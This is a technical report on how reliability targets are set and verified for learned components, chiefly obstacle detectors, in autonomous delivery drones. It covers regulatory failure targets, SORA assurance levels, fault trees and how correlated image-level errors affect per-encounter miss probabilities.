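# Reliability engineering of machine-learning components in autonomous drone flight control

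## Learned components in drone flight control, and what reliability means for them

Reliability engineering is the discipline of estimating how often a system will fail and designing it to fail rarely enough. It has traditionally dealt with physical parts such as bearings, relays and processors. Autonomous drones, which fly without a pilot steering them, add a newer kind of part, the neural network. This is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training on example data, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Delivery drones already use such networks to detect people, obstacles and other aircraft, and researchers have flown drones in which a network commands the motors directly. Anyone who has to show that such a drone crashes rarely enough must either estimate how often the network fails or justify not having an estimate.

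A learned component consists of a trained model, the code that processes its input and output, and the hardware that runs them. The pre-processing code scales and crops the camera image, and the post-processing code turns the model's raw output into a decision. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, defines the component the same way so that a safety assessment can treat it as one item.

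### From sensor to motor

PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, divides flight control into stages that pass messages to one another. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, mostly a thousand times a second. An estimator combines these readings with data from other sensors to estimate the vehicle's state, which includes its position and its attitude (how it is tilted and which way it points). A navigator, which runs much more slowly, plans the route and sends the next target position. Controllers then compare the desired state with the estimated one and compute a correction. The position controller, for instance, outputs a tilt and a thrust that will move the drone towards its goal, and faster inner loops hold that tilt. Finally, the mixer translates the force commands into a separate command for each motor.

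Obstacle and traffic detection is a separate input to this chain, and often runs on a second, more powerful onboard computer. When it reports an obstacle, the planner chooses another path. If an obstacle such as a wire goes unreported, the drone continues on its original path and can hit it even if every later stage works perfectly.

Trained networks have entered commercial service as detectors. Amazon says the perception system of its MK30 delivery drone uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. According to *A drone program taking flight*, Amazon's account of its drone programme, stereo vision, an older method that computes distance by comparing several camera views, finds static objects such as chimneys, while learned algorithms find moving ones such as paragliders. The two run in parallel during the descent into a customer's yard. Zipline, another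 delivery company, lowers a small pod on a line from an aircraft hovering about 100 metres up. In *Inside Zipline’s Autonomous System*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of Zipline's investors, Zipline's managers say that AI software on the pod's own graphics processor selects the spot for the package. These accounts come from the companies themselves and include no error rates for the networks. Neither company describes a learned controller for the aircraft's motors.

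Neural networks have controlled drone motors directly, but so far only in experiments. In *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the entire PX4 cascade, from position controller to mixer, with one small network. It has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and about 3,200 adjustable parameters. According to PX4's *Neural Networks*, its fifteen inputs are the position error, six numbers for the attitude, and the linear and angular velocities, and its four outputs are motor forces. One pass takes about 93 microseconds on an ordinary flight-control chip. The researchers took off under the conventional controller, switched to the network in mid-air, flew a square and switched back to land. Tracking was similar in simulation and in reality, but the motor commands differed more, which the researchers attributed to poor estimates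 of how fast the motors respond. A motion-capture system supplied very accurate positions during the flights, so they show that the method works but provide almost no evidence of how often it would fail outdoors.

In 2026, PX4 added this controller to version 1.17 as "a research and bench-testing path", according to its release announcement. Version 1.18 has since replaced 1.17 as the stable release, and the project's documentation still labels this module and PX4's other neural control module, a pre-trained one that adapts to different quadcopters, as experimental. Conventional code therefore still handles estimation and stabilisation in ordinary PX4 flight. Learned detectors matter most for present-day reliability work, and most of the examples below concern them.

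### Rates, demands and faults

A hypothetical delivery drone with illustrative figures helps define the terms. The drone may crash at most once per 10,000 flight hours (1e-4 per hour), and its learned obstacle detector may cause at most a tenth of that, or 1e-5 crashes per hour. The drone meets an obstacle once every ten hours. If every missed obstacle causes a crash, the detector may miss at most one obstacle in 10,000 encounters.

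The first two figures are failure rates, measured in failures per unit of time. The last is a probability per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the component has to act. For a detector, the demand is an encounter, meaning one approach to one obstacle, and the miss probability per encounter is the chance that the detector fails to report the obstacle at any useful point during that approach. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses a closely related quantity, the probability of dangerous failure on demand. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies these terms to chatbots and points out that a per-demand figure describes the response to the next random demand, not reliability over a period of time. To convert one to the other, an engineer must know how often demands occur, which for drones depends on where they fly.

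Failures also differ in origin. A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown or upset, such as a cracked solder joint or a memory bit flipped by radiation, and engineers can describe its timing with a rate. A systematic fault is a flaw in design, code, data or training that produces the same wrong output whenever the same conditions recur. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* counts malfunction and unintended function as failures alongside loss of function. A detector whose processor has stopped is easy to notice, but one that misses a power line and reports clear air gives the same output as a working detector with nothing ahead of it.

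Safety assessment starts from the aircraft and works down to its parts. A failure condition is an aircraft-level state with safety effects, such as loss of control, caused by one or more failures. Its safety target is the highest acceptable average probability of that state, per flight hour or per flight, with stricter targets for worse effects. Pai's example of a mild case is a failure condition that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's workload. The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), which is US guidance on small aeroplanes, allows such a condition a probability of up to 1e-3 per flight hour.

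A component's operational design domain is the specified range of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as daylight, light rain and altitudes within set limits. Its operating profile is how often each of those conditions occurs in actual use. Two operators can share a domain but have different profiles if, for example, one delivers over farmland and the other between suburban gardens.

### Why airborne software has no failure rate

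Engineers know from experience how often a physical part fails, and they can combine the failure rates of many parts into a probability for the system. Design errors do not fit into this calculation. According to *Introduction to DO-178C* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, the industry has no agreed way to calculate how often a design error will cause a failure. Code does not wear out. An error in it is present from the first flight but harmless until an input triggers it.

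In aviation, each item receives a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development process must be according to how severe its failure would be. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, ties the level to the worst credible failure condition. The usual rulebook for software is DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. The European regulator, EASA, accepts it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* as one way to comply, but does not require it. Higher levels require more reviews, tests and traceability between requirements and code, and people independent of the developers must do some of this work. RTCA warns in DO-178C that reaching a level does not imply any particular failure rate for the software, and that safety assessors cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates.

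The warning is needed because guides to the standard often print levels and failure rates side by side. The table of levels in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, for example, has a column headed "Failure rate". Those rates apply to the failure condition at aircraft level. As Pai explains, the severity of that condition sets both the numerical target and the process level. This is the only link between the two. Recommended practice leaves errors in conventional software out of the probabilities that engineers add up in a fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine into a failure condition). Leaving them out is reasonable only if the process has removed the errors that matter.

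That assumption is hard to keep for a trained network. A programmer who finds an error in ordinary code can correct it, and it is at least sensible to aim for no known errors. The developers of a detector expect from the start that it will misread some share of new images, and they can usually estimate that share roughly from test results. It would be odd to leave a known error rate out of the sum. Pai expects future rules, which are still being developed, to give learned components both an assurance level and a numerical target.

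### A probability for something that never varies

Most airborne networks under discussion are frozen, meaning that training ends before the flight and the parameters stay fixed. Such a network returns the same output for the same input, even ten years later. It does not fail at a particular moment the way a bearing does, so it is not obvious how it can have a failure probability.

Pai's answer is to put the chance in the inputs. Let $X$ be the set of possible inputs, $\Pr_X(x)$ the probability that input $x$ occurs in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ a marker that equals 1 if the network $f$ answers $x$ wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. Then

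$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x).$$

The formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the same sum and identifies it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. When each answer is scored as either right or wrong, the sum is also what machine-learning researchers call the generalization error, the expected error on inputs from the operating profile.

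Three conditions are enough to show how this works. The shares are illustrative, and the table is simplified so that the detector gives the same answer throughout each condition.

| Condition at the encounter | Encounters in 10,000 | Obstacle reported? | Marker | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 9,700 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Low sun | 299 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Wires against trees | 1 | No | 1 | 0.0001 |

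The total is 0.0001, or one miss in 10,000 encounters, which is exactly the limit for the illustrative drone. The detector is deterministic and always misses wires against trees, so the only uncertainty is whether the next obstacle will be such a wire.

In practice, a detector will get some low-sun images right and others wrong, so a miss fraction for each condition replaces the marker. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with groups of language models, takes this approach. It divides the demands into separate classes of similar difficulty, assesses each class from test results, and weights the results by the operating profile. Such estimates are unavoidable because nobody can compute the full sum. Even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits.

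Those who accept the figure treat it as a probability like any other. If encounters kept arriving according to the profile, the share of misses would settle at that value. The figure can also enter a fault tree alongside hardware failures. Pai does this with a learned detector of runway signs, and acknowledges that it departs from normal practice. A bearing also obeys deterministic physics, and its failure rate also summarises conditions that nobody tracks individually.

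The comparison with a bearing is weaker than it looks, though, because the detector's reliability figure depends on the operating profile, and the frequencies of rare conditions are the hardest to estimate. If the operator opens a route on which wires against trees make up one encounter in 100, the same detector's miss probability rises to one in 100. At one encounter every ten hours, it now causes 1e-3 crashes per flight hour, ten times the allowance for the whole drone. Such a change is plausible, since Amazon lists clotheslines, telephone wires and electrical wires among the things a customer's yard may contain.

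Flight logs are of limited help because they can miss rare conditions. At the illustrative rate, logging 10,000 encounters takes 100,000 flight hours, and a condition with a true share of one in 10,000 still has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it does not appear, an assessor who took the profile directly from the log would conclude that the detector never fails. *More Agents, More Reliable?* rejects reliance on a single assumed profile when usage logs are small and includes the uncertainty about usage in the result. This represents the uncertainty better, but the resulting range may be too wide to be useful. Profiles also drift as seasons and routes change. Pai proposes describing the operational design domain carefully and stating how long the inputs should stay stable, which limits the problem but does not solve it.

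The other complaint is that an average miss rate hides the dependence between misses. A drone that misses the wires behind one customer's house will probably miss them on the next delivery too, as will every other drone with the same network. Repeated misses are probable rather than certain because light and viewing angle vary, and the network is guaranteed to give the same output only for an identical image. Two misses in a row are therefore more likely than the 1e-8 that independence would imply in the illustrative case. Consecutive camera frames within a single approach are also nearly identical, so a second look adds much less than a second independent chance would.

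Pai concedes this point about frames but argues that treating misses as random is legitimate for writing a requirement, and that engineers must then verify the finished component on realistic, correlated image sequences. This seems right, but it moves the difficulty to verification, where someone still has to choose the sequences and decide how much each condition counts. The two camps agree on the sum but disagree about whether anyone knows the weights well enough to use it, and the answer will differ between an operator who flies one surveyed route and a company that expands into new towns every month. Anyone claiming one miss in 10,000 encounters should at least publish the assumed profile and the miss fraction for each condition alongside the claim. Without them, a buyer cannot tell a detector that misses a few obstacles everywhere from one that misses every wire in front of a tree.

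## Setting the failure target for the whole drone

So far, this report has assumed a limit of one crash per 10,000 flight hours for its example drone. Regulators derive such limits in two ways. They can grade each failure condition by the severity of its effects and allow a lower probability for the more severe ones, or they can set an acceptable number of deaths per flight hour and calculate how often the aircraft may crash without exceeding it. The first method was developed for aircraft with people on board, and the second suits drones better.

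### Targets from severity

The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E*, the US guidance on small aeroplanes, grades failure conditions that affect safety from minor to catastrophic. A major condition significantly reduces safety margins and may injure occupants. A hazardous one may seriously injure or kill an occupant, and a catastrophic one normally destroys the aircraft and kills several people. The allowed probability depends on both the severity of the condition and the class of aeroplane. The last column gives the development assurance level for a primary system whose failure would be catastrophic, where A is the most rigorous level.

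| Class of aeroplane | Minor | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: one piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 1e-3 | 1e-4 | 1e-5 | 1e-6 | C |
| II: several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 1e-3 | 1e-5 | 1e-6 | 1e-7 | C |
| III: over 6,000 lb | 1e-3 | 1e-5 | 1e-7 | 1e-8 | B |
| IV: commuter aeroplanes | 1e-3 | 1e-5 | 1e-7 | 1e-9 | A |

The FAA derived the Class I figure from accident history. Light single-engine aeroplanes had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility, and failures of the aeroplane's systems caused about 10% of them. That gives 1e-5 per hour for all system failures together. The FAA then assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 1e-6 per hour. Ten is a round number, and the FAA accepts that aeroplanes with considerably more such conditions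 may need stricter limits. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

For large aeroplanes, the usual derivation starts from one serious accident per million hours and attributes about 10% of such accidents to system failures, which gives 1e-7 per hour. Dividing this among an assumed hundred potentially catastrophic conditions leaves 1e-9 per hour for each. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA chose the same figure for electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so a manufacturer can only argue by analysis that its aircraft meets this figure.

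These grades fit drones badly because they mostly describe harm to people on board. A drone that breaks up over an empty field hurts nobody, while an undamaged one that descends onto a bystander may kill. EASA's Special Condition Light-UAS, its design requirements for drones of up to 600 kg that carry no people, still uses the severity terms. Under its rules for medium-risk operations, a catastrophic failure condition should not reasonably be expected to result from any single failure. The means of compliance, which are the ways of showing compliance that EASA accepts, link this requirement to an assurance level for the operation, which comes from the second method.

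### Targets from the risk to people

Let $F$ be the expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour, $\lambda$ the crash rate per flight hour, $D$ the number of people per square metre, $A$ the area in square metres that a crashing drone sweeps, and $p$ the chance that a person in that area dies. The average number of people in the crash area is $D \times A$. Multiplying by $p$ gives the expected deaths per crash, and multiplying by the crash rate gives the deaths per hour:

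$$F = \lambda\,D\,A\,p, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{D\,A\,p}.$$

JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) gives a widely used value for $F_{\max}$, one death per million flight hours. JARUS is a group of national aviation authorities, and staff from Wing, Zipline and Amazon also worked on SORA. The limit covers only people who have no part in the operation. JARUS chose it so that drones would pose no more risk to them than crewed aviation does.

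Suppose the illustrative drone flies over 1,000 people per square kilometre, which is 0.001 per square metre. With a crash area of 20 square metres, a crash hits 0.02 people on average. If half of those hit die, each crash kills an average of 0.01 people. A limit of 1e-6 deaths per hour therefore allows 1e-4 crashes per hour, which is the limit the previous section assumed.

A parachute relaxes the limit. If, again for illustration, it opens in 90% of crashes and then cuts the chance of death from 0.5 to 0.05, the average chance of death per crash is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.095$. The drone may then crash about five times as often as it could without a parachute, compared with ten times if the parachute always opened. The tenth of crashes in which it stays shut account for more than half of the remaining risk.

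| People per square kilometre | Deaths per crash, no parachute | Crashes allowed per flight hour | Allowed with the parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0005 | 2e-3 | 1e-2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1e-4 | 5e-4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1e-5 | 5e-5 |

The same drone is therefore allowed to crash 200 times as often over small farms as over a dense city. For a learned obstacle detector, the parachute column is probably too generous, because a drone that hits an undetected wire just above a garden may reach the ground before a parachute can open. An engineer should calculate the parachute's benefit separately for crashes at low height, since a poor detector is likely to cause crashes of this kind.

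EASA defines the critical area of a crash as the area in which a person would be expected to die. This definition already includes the chance of death, so multiplying by 0.5 again would count it twice. The standard JARUS model assumes the long, shallow crash of a fixed-wing aircraft, which covers more ground than the steep fall typical of a multirotor. EASA therefore offers a second model for impacts steeper than 60 degrees. In a comment published by EASA, S. Pizziol warned that the guidance might not be conservative, because a loss of control also includes human error and controlled flight into terrain. This concern is particularly relevant to learned detectors, because a multirotor that flies at speed into something it failed to detect may not fall straight down.

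### From the formula to SORA's assurance levels

SORA replaces the formula with tables so that an operator can find the requirements for a flight without estimating each term. The operator first looks up a ground-risk class, from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, its maximum speed and the highest population density under the planned flight and its safety buffer. A drone up to 3 metres across and no faster than 35 metres per second, flying over 1,000 people per square kilometre, is in class 6. If the drone cannot break through the roof of an ordinary house and does not fly over large open-air crowds, the operator may subtract one point. The operator may subtract one or two more for measures that soften the impact, such as a parachute, depending on how good the measures are and how strong the evidence for them is. Each point subtracted represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk.

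A separate scale, the air-risk class, rates the risk of collision with crewed aircraft from a, where such aircraft are almost absent, to d, the highest-risk airspace. JARUS sets the limit at one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mainly by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control separates them. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a paper in the register of Estonia's transport authority, assumes that every collision kills everyone on board, with 5 people in a light aircraft and 500 in an airliner. Under these assumptions, both limits come to 5e-7 deaths per flight hour.

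The two classes together determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, from I to VI. Each level corresponds to a maximum rate of loss of control, which falls tenfold per level from one per ten flight hours at SAIL I to one per million at SAIL VI. The example drone, in ground-risk class 5 after the credit for roofs, gets SAIL IV in quiet airspace. Its maximum rate is therefore 1e-4 per hour, which agrees with the formula. A parachute worth one point lowers the drone to SAIL III. In air-risk class c, though, the drone stays at SAIL IV however good the parachute is, because a parachute doesn't protect the crew of an aircraft that the drone hits.

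JARUS defines loss of control as any situation whose outcome depends largely on luck. This includes crashes, exits from the approved flight volume, and unplanned flight terminations inside it. Losses of control caused by operator error or bad weather also count, so equipment failures must account for only part of the allowance. The illustrative example treats 1e-4 as a limit on crashes alone, which makes it slightly more lenient than SORA.

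JARUS says that a SAIL maps the maximum loss-of-control rate to a set of safety measures but "is not quantitative", so it should not be read as a measured failure rate. An operator must show compliance with up to 17 safety objectives, at a robustness that rises with the SAIL. Robustness combines how well a measure reduces risk with how good the evidence for it is, and the weaker of the two sets the grade. For the objective that the design consider safety and reliability, SAIL III requires low robustness, for which the applicant's own declaration is generally enough. SAIL IV requires medium robustness and supporting evidence, typically from tests or operations. At SAIL II, applicants normally need not show compliance with this objective. However, JARUS has extra guidance for designs with novel or complex features and very little operating experience, which would describe many learned detectors.

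An operator can therefore meet every SAIL IV objective without anyone having shown that the drone loses control less than once in 10,000 hours. The rates are best understood as what the experts expect the measures to achieve. Relying on their judgment may be reasonable for motors and batteries, which have a long track record, but there is much less experience with how well the same measures work for neural networks.

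The mismatch between SORA and the severity method also makes it hard for designers to grade a loss of control. In another comment published by EASA, Pizziol calculated that the target for deaths is the same at every SAIL, so SAIL III implies about 1,000 losses of control for each death. At that level, an engineer who grades every loss of control as catastrophic is designing for an event that kills about once in a thousand times. A lower grade is hard to defend at SAIL VI, where the same calculation gives one loss of control per death, so the grade has to depend on where the drone flies as well as on what fails.

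SORA is now part of official practice in the EU and the UK. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) contains SORA's targets and assurance levels. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* allows an operator to rely on a drone configuration that already holds a certificate for a given SAIL.

### Certifying a drone by flying it

The FAA has taken a more direct approach with some delivery drones. Under its durability-and-reliability process, the manufacturer describes the intended operation and its limits, then flies the complete aircraft for an agreed number of hours under those conditions. The flights must include the extremes of weight, wind and temperature that the manufacturer wants approved. No failure may cause the drone to go out of control, leave the permitted area or make an emergency landing outside the planned recovery zone. Separate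 tests induce likely failures, such as the loss of a motor, satellite positioning or the radio link, to check that the drone stays under control.

In 2022, Matternet's M2 became the first delivery drone to receive a type certificate through this process. The M2 has four rotors and weighs 29 pounds, including a four-pound payload. A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design, and manufacturers of larger aircraft normally earn one by showing, system by system, that they comply with detailed rules. For the M2, much of the evidence was the flight record of the whole aircraft.

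This is almost the reverse of the FAA's practice for small aeroplanes. In its guidance on severity, the FAA warns against applying probability values to ordinary certification flights because the sample is too small, and instead asks applicants to find and correct the root cause of each safety-relevant failure. Durability-and-reliability testing provides a much larger sample, and small drones are cheap enough to make this practical.

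Testing the whole drone is attractive for learned components because engineers don't have to separate the network's failures from those of other parts. If a detector error sends the drone into a tree, the test records a crash. But the test only exercises the detector when something is in the way. At the illustrative rate of one obstacle every ten hours, 1,000 flight hours contain about 100 encounters. A detector that misses one obstacle in 100, a hundred times the allowed rate, would have about a 37% chance of catching them all. A clean flight record is therefore better evidence for motors, which run throughout every flight, than for obstacle detection. Even for motors, the number of failure-free hours limits what a manufacturer can claim.

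### The proposed Part 108

US operators still need individual permission for most flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA proposed a general rule for such flights, Part 108, in August 2025. According to AVweb, the White House's regulatory review office has had the final version since 10 July 2026, and the FAA must by law issue it by 7 December 2026. The review was still under way on 3 December 2026.

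Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA instead of obtaining a type certificate. This should be quicker than certifying each design. The proposal describes what hardware and software must do but does not set a crash rate per flight hour, and it leaves much of the method of proof to the standards. A numerical target for a learned detector would therefore have to come from those standards or from the manufacturer's own analysis.

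The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments dealt with right of way. The FAA took further comments on the subject until February 2026. The change would make pilots legally responsible for some of the avoidance that would otherwise depend on the drone's traffic detector. It would not make small drones easier for pilots to see, so engineers should be slow to relax the detector's failure target in response.

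### What a single average rate hides

The ground-risk formula multiplies an average crash rate by an average population density, which is valid only if the drone is no more likely to crash where people are. A learned detector may well break this condition, because towns contain more wires, cranes and glass than fields do. Suppose the illustrative drone spends 90% of its time over 100 people per square kilometre and 10% over 9,100. The average density is still 1,000, so the formula still allows 1e-4 crashes per hour. But if all the crashes happen in the town, each one kills 0.091 people on average, and the drone causes 9.1e-6 deaths per hour, about nine times the limit. The error would be worse for a network that looks for people in a customer's yard, because it can fail to detect a person only when someone is there.

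SORA guards against part of this by using the highest population density in the flight area instead of the average. The consultancy Egis notes in *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem* that operators used to average the density along the route. JARUS thinks that approach suits passengers, who are exposed for the whole flight, better than people on the ground. Egis explored how to account for the time the drone spends over each place. *Quantifying Risk of Ground Impact Fatalities for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2018) goes further and calculates the risk almost continuously along the flight path. For drones with learned detectors, this finer calculation is only an improvement if it also varies the crash rate along the path, instead of using a single guess for the whole flight.

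Flight length also affects the hourly failure rate. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* explains that regulators take the average probability of a failure condition over all flights in an aircraft's life and divide it by the average flight length. A danger that arises once per flight therefore looks smaller on long flights. MathPages compares two systems that both have a rate of 1e-9 per hour on ten-hour flights, one whose risk grows with flight time and one whose risk per flight is fixed. On two-hour flights, the second system's rate is five times higher. Delivery drones may resemble the second system, because many obstacles stand near the delivery point. If the operator halves the length of its flights and meets as many obstacles on each delivery as before, each delivery will be as safe as it was, but the illustrative detector will cause 2e-5 crashes per hour, double its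 allowance.

A rate per hour also does not limit the total harm. A fleet that flies a million hours a year at exactly the permitted rates would crash about 100 times and kill about one bystander each year. If most of those flights serve one town, its residents bear most of that risk, even though each flight meets the target. To protect them, a regulator would also need a yearly limit on the risk to each neighbourhood.

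## Turning the aircraft target into requirements on the network

A crash limit for the whole drone is little help to the developers of its obstacle detector. They need to know how many obstacles the detector may miss and, because it works on one camera image at a time, how many images it may get wrong. Engineers have long used fault trees to divide an aircraft's limit among its systems, but converting one system's share into an error rate per image is newer. The simplest calculation assumes that a network's errors in successive images are independent, which is usually false and can change the answer a thousandfold.

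### Dividing the limit

A fault tree has one failure condition at the top, such as a crash, and the events that can cause it underneath, joined by gates. An OR gate means any one event below it is enough, and engineers add the probabilities if the events are rare. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen together, and engineers multiply the probabilities if the events are independent.

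In the illustrative drone, an OR gate joins the causes of a crash:

| Cause | Crashes allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Missed obstacles | 1e-5 |
| Computer | 1e-5 |
| Propulsion, battery, navigation and radio link together | 8e-5 |
| Total | 1e-4 |

The computer's allowance covers hardware failures, including those that stop the detector, while the allowance for missed obstacles covers wrong outputs from a network running on working hardware.

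AND gates lower in the tree let a part fail more often than it is allowed to cause crashes. Suppose the drone loses its radio link once in 100 hours but crashes only if its automatic return also fails, which happens one time in 1,000. Lost links then cause 1e-2 × 1e-3 = 1e-5 crashes per hour. This multiplication is wrong if one event can cause both failures. For example, a jammer that blocks both the link and the satellite positioning needed for the return would make crashes far more frequent than 1e-5 per hour.

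Engineers have no formula for setting the shares. Pai describes them working down the tree using rules of thumb, and checking from the bottom up that the shares combine to no more than the limit. They can therefore trade shares between systems, and better motors may well cost less than a better network. If the detector's developers can only reach three misses in 10,000 encounters, missed obstacles will cause 3e-5 crashes per hour, and the other systems' combined share must shrink by 2e-5.

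### From flight hours to encounters

The detector can only cause this kind of crash when an obstacle is in the way, so its branch of the tree contains an AND gate. Let $a$ be the allowance in crashes per hour, $r$ the number of encounters per hour, and $c$ the chance that a missed obstacle leads to a crash. The highest acceptable miss probability per encounter is

$$q_{\max} = \frac{a}{r\,c}.$$

For the illustrative drone, $a$ is 1e-5, $r$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 1, so the limit is 1e-4, or one miss in 10,000 encounters. Setting $c$ to 1 is cautious, since a drone will sometimes pass beside an obstacle it never detected. If only one miss in five led to a crash, the limit would rise to 5e-4, but the engineer would need evidence for that fraction.

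The people who test the detector must count encounters the same way as the people who wrote the requirement. Three parallel wires across a garden are one encounter if the drone has to avoid them all with one manoeuvre. Counting them as three would make a test look three times as extensive as it was.

### From encounters to images

Pai works through the next step for an emergency braking system on a taxiing aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, and a network looks for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. When the system confirms a sign, it alerts the crew. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) assessed an earlier version of this design in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and Pai keeps most of their figures.

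The pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 1e-3 per flight hour. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) also rates failures of a similar sign reader as minor when the device only informs the crew, but assigns development assurance level A or B, the two most rigorous, when its output feeds autonomous control of the aircraft. A delivery drone has no pilot looking out of the window, so its detector can use the same method but should have a stricter target.

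The fault tree allows 4e-4 failures per flight for signs that the system does not confirm. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves the figure to 2e-4 and states it per taxi operation. The rest of the calculation covers one approach to one sign, so this figure corresponds to the drone's miss probability per encounter. The earlier tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai corrects this, since an alert can be missing while every part of the system is running.

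The aircraft's speed limits how many images the system can collect before it must decide whether a sign is present. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The network has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect images. The system collects 12 in that time and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6, which need not be consecutive, so it fails to confirm a sign that the network misses in 7 or more.

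Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the images are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

Each term gives the probability of exactly $i$ misses, and the binomial coefficient counts the ways those misses can fall among the 12 images. In a fault tree, this is a voting gate, which lies between an OR gate (one miss is enough) and an AND gate (all 12 must be misses).

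The result equals the target of 2e-4 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai rounds this down to a requirement of 0.1, at which the formula gives about 5e-5, a quarter of the target. A network may therefore miss the sign in one image out of ten while the system misses one sign in 20,000. The calculation is appealing because a good network can achieve an error rate of 10%.

Pai adds a limit of 0.187 on the share of misses within one set of 12 images, which is one standard deviation above the expected share. This limit works better as a warning than as a pass mark. A detector that exactly met the 0.1 requirement, with independent misses, would exceed the limit in about 11% of approaches, and nearly all of those would still end in a confirmed sign.

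### How many test images

A test can only estimate $p$. To decide how many images the test needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average over independent samples lies far from the true value. If $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated difference and $\delta$ the highest acceptable probability of exceeding it, the required number of samples is

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

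Pai sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and $\delta$ to 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. If the network misses the sign in at most 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, which meets the target.

Pai calls the number pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data. His alternative, a normal approximation, would need only about 7,000 images. With either method, halving the tolerance quadruples the sample. Pai's choice of $\delta$ is less convincing. He picks a value close to the safety target, but the target limits how often the system fails in use, while $\delta$ is the chance that the test sample misleads the engineer, so a strict target does not justify a strict $\delta$.

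Dmitriev and colleagues had reached a looser requirement, a miss probability of up to 0.19 per image with five detections needed for confirmation. They used a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Pai reports that they gave little justification for this choice and acknowledged that a binomial would be more precise. Most of the difference comes from the confirmation threshold, since Pai's formula allows a miss probability of about 0.17 when five detections are needed instead of six. At 0.19, the formula gives a failure probability of about 4e-4, twice the target. When comparing per-image requirements from different projects, it therefore helps to check the confirmation rule before the statistics.

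### When images fail together

Suppose the illustrative drone takes 12 usable images of each obstacle and applies the same 6-of-12 rule. If the images are independent, a limit of 1e-4 per encounter allows a miss probability of about 0.11 per image. If the images instead all succeed or fail together, the rule doesn't help, and the limit per image is also 1e-4, about 1,100 times lower.

Real detectors lie somewhere in between. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that standard tracking models treat successive detections as independent, and calls this assumption unrealistic when updates are frequent, because detections close together in time are highly correlated.

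The average miss rate per image cannot reveal the problem. All three detectors in this illustrative table meet a requirement of 0.1 misses per image:

| How the misses fall | Misses per image | Obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Independently at 0.05, except that the detector misses 1% of obstacles in every image | 0.06 | 1 in 100 |
| All within the same tenth of encounters | 0.10 | 1 in 10 |

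The detector in the middle row has the lowest miss rate per image, but it misses 200 times as many obstacles as the detector in the row above.

Research on self-driving cars supports the same conclusion. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the share of moments with a detection rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which considers a stopped car ahead, the tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each image had an independent 0.1 probability of a miss, the probability of missing any given 14 images in a row would be 1e-14. That figure isn't credible, because a single patch of glare can last for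 14 images.

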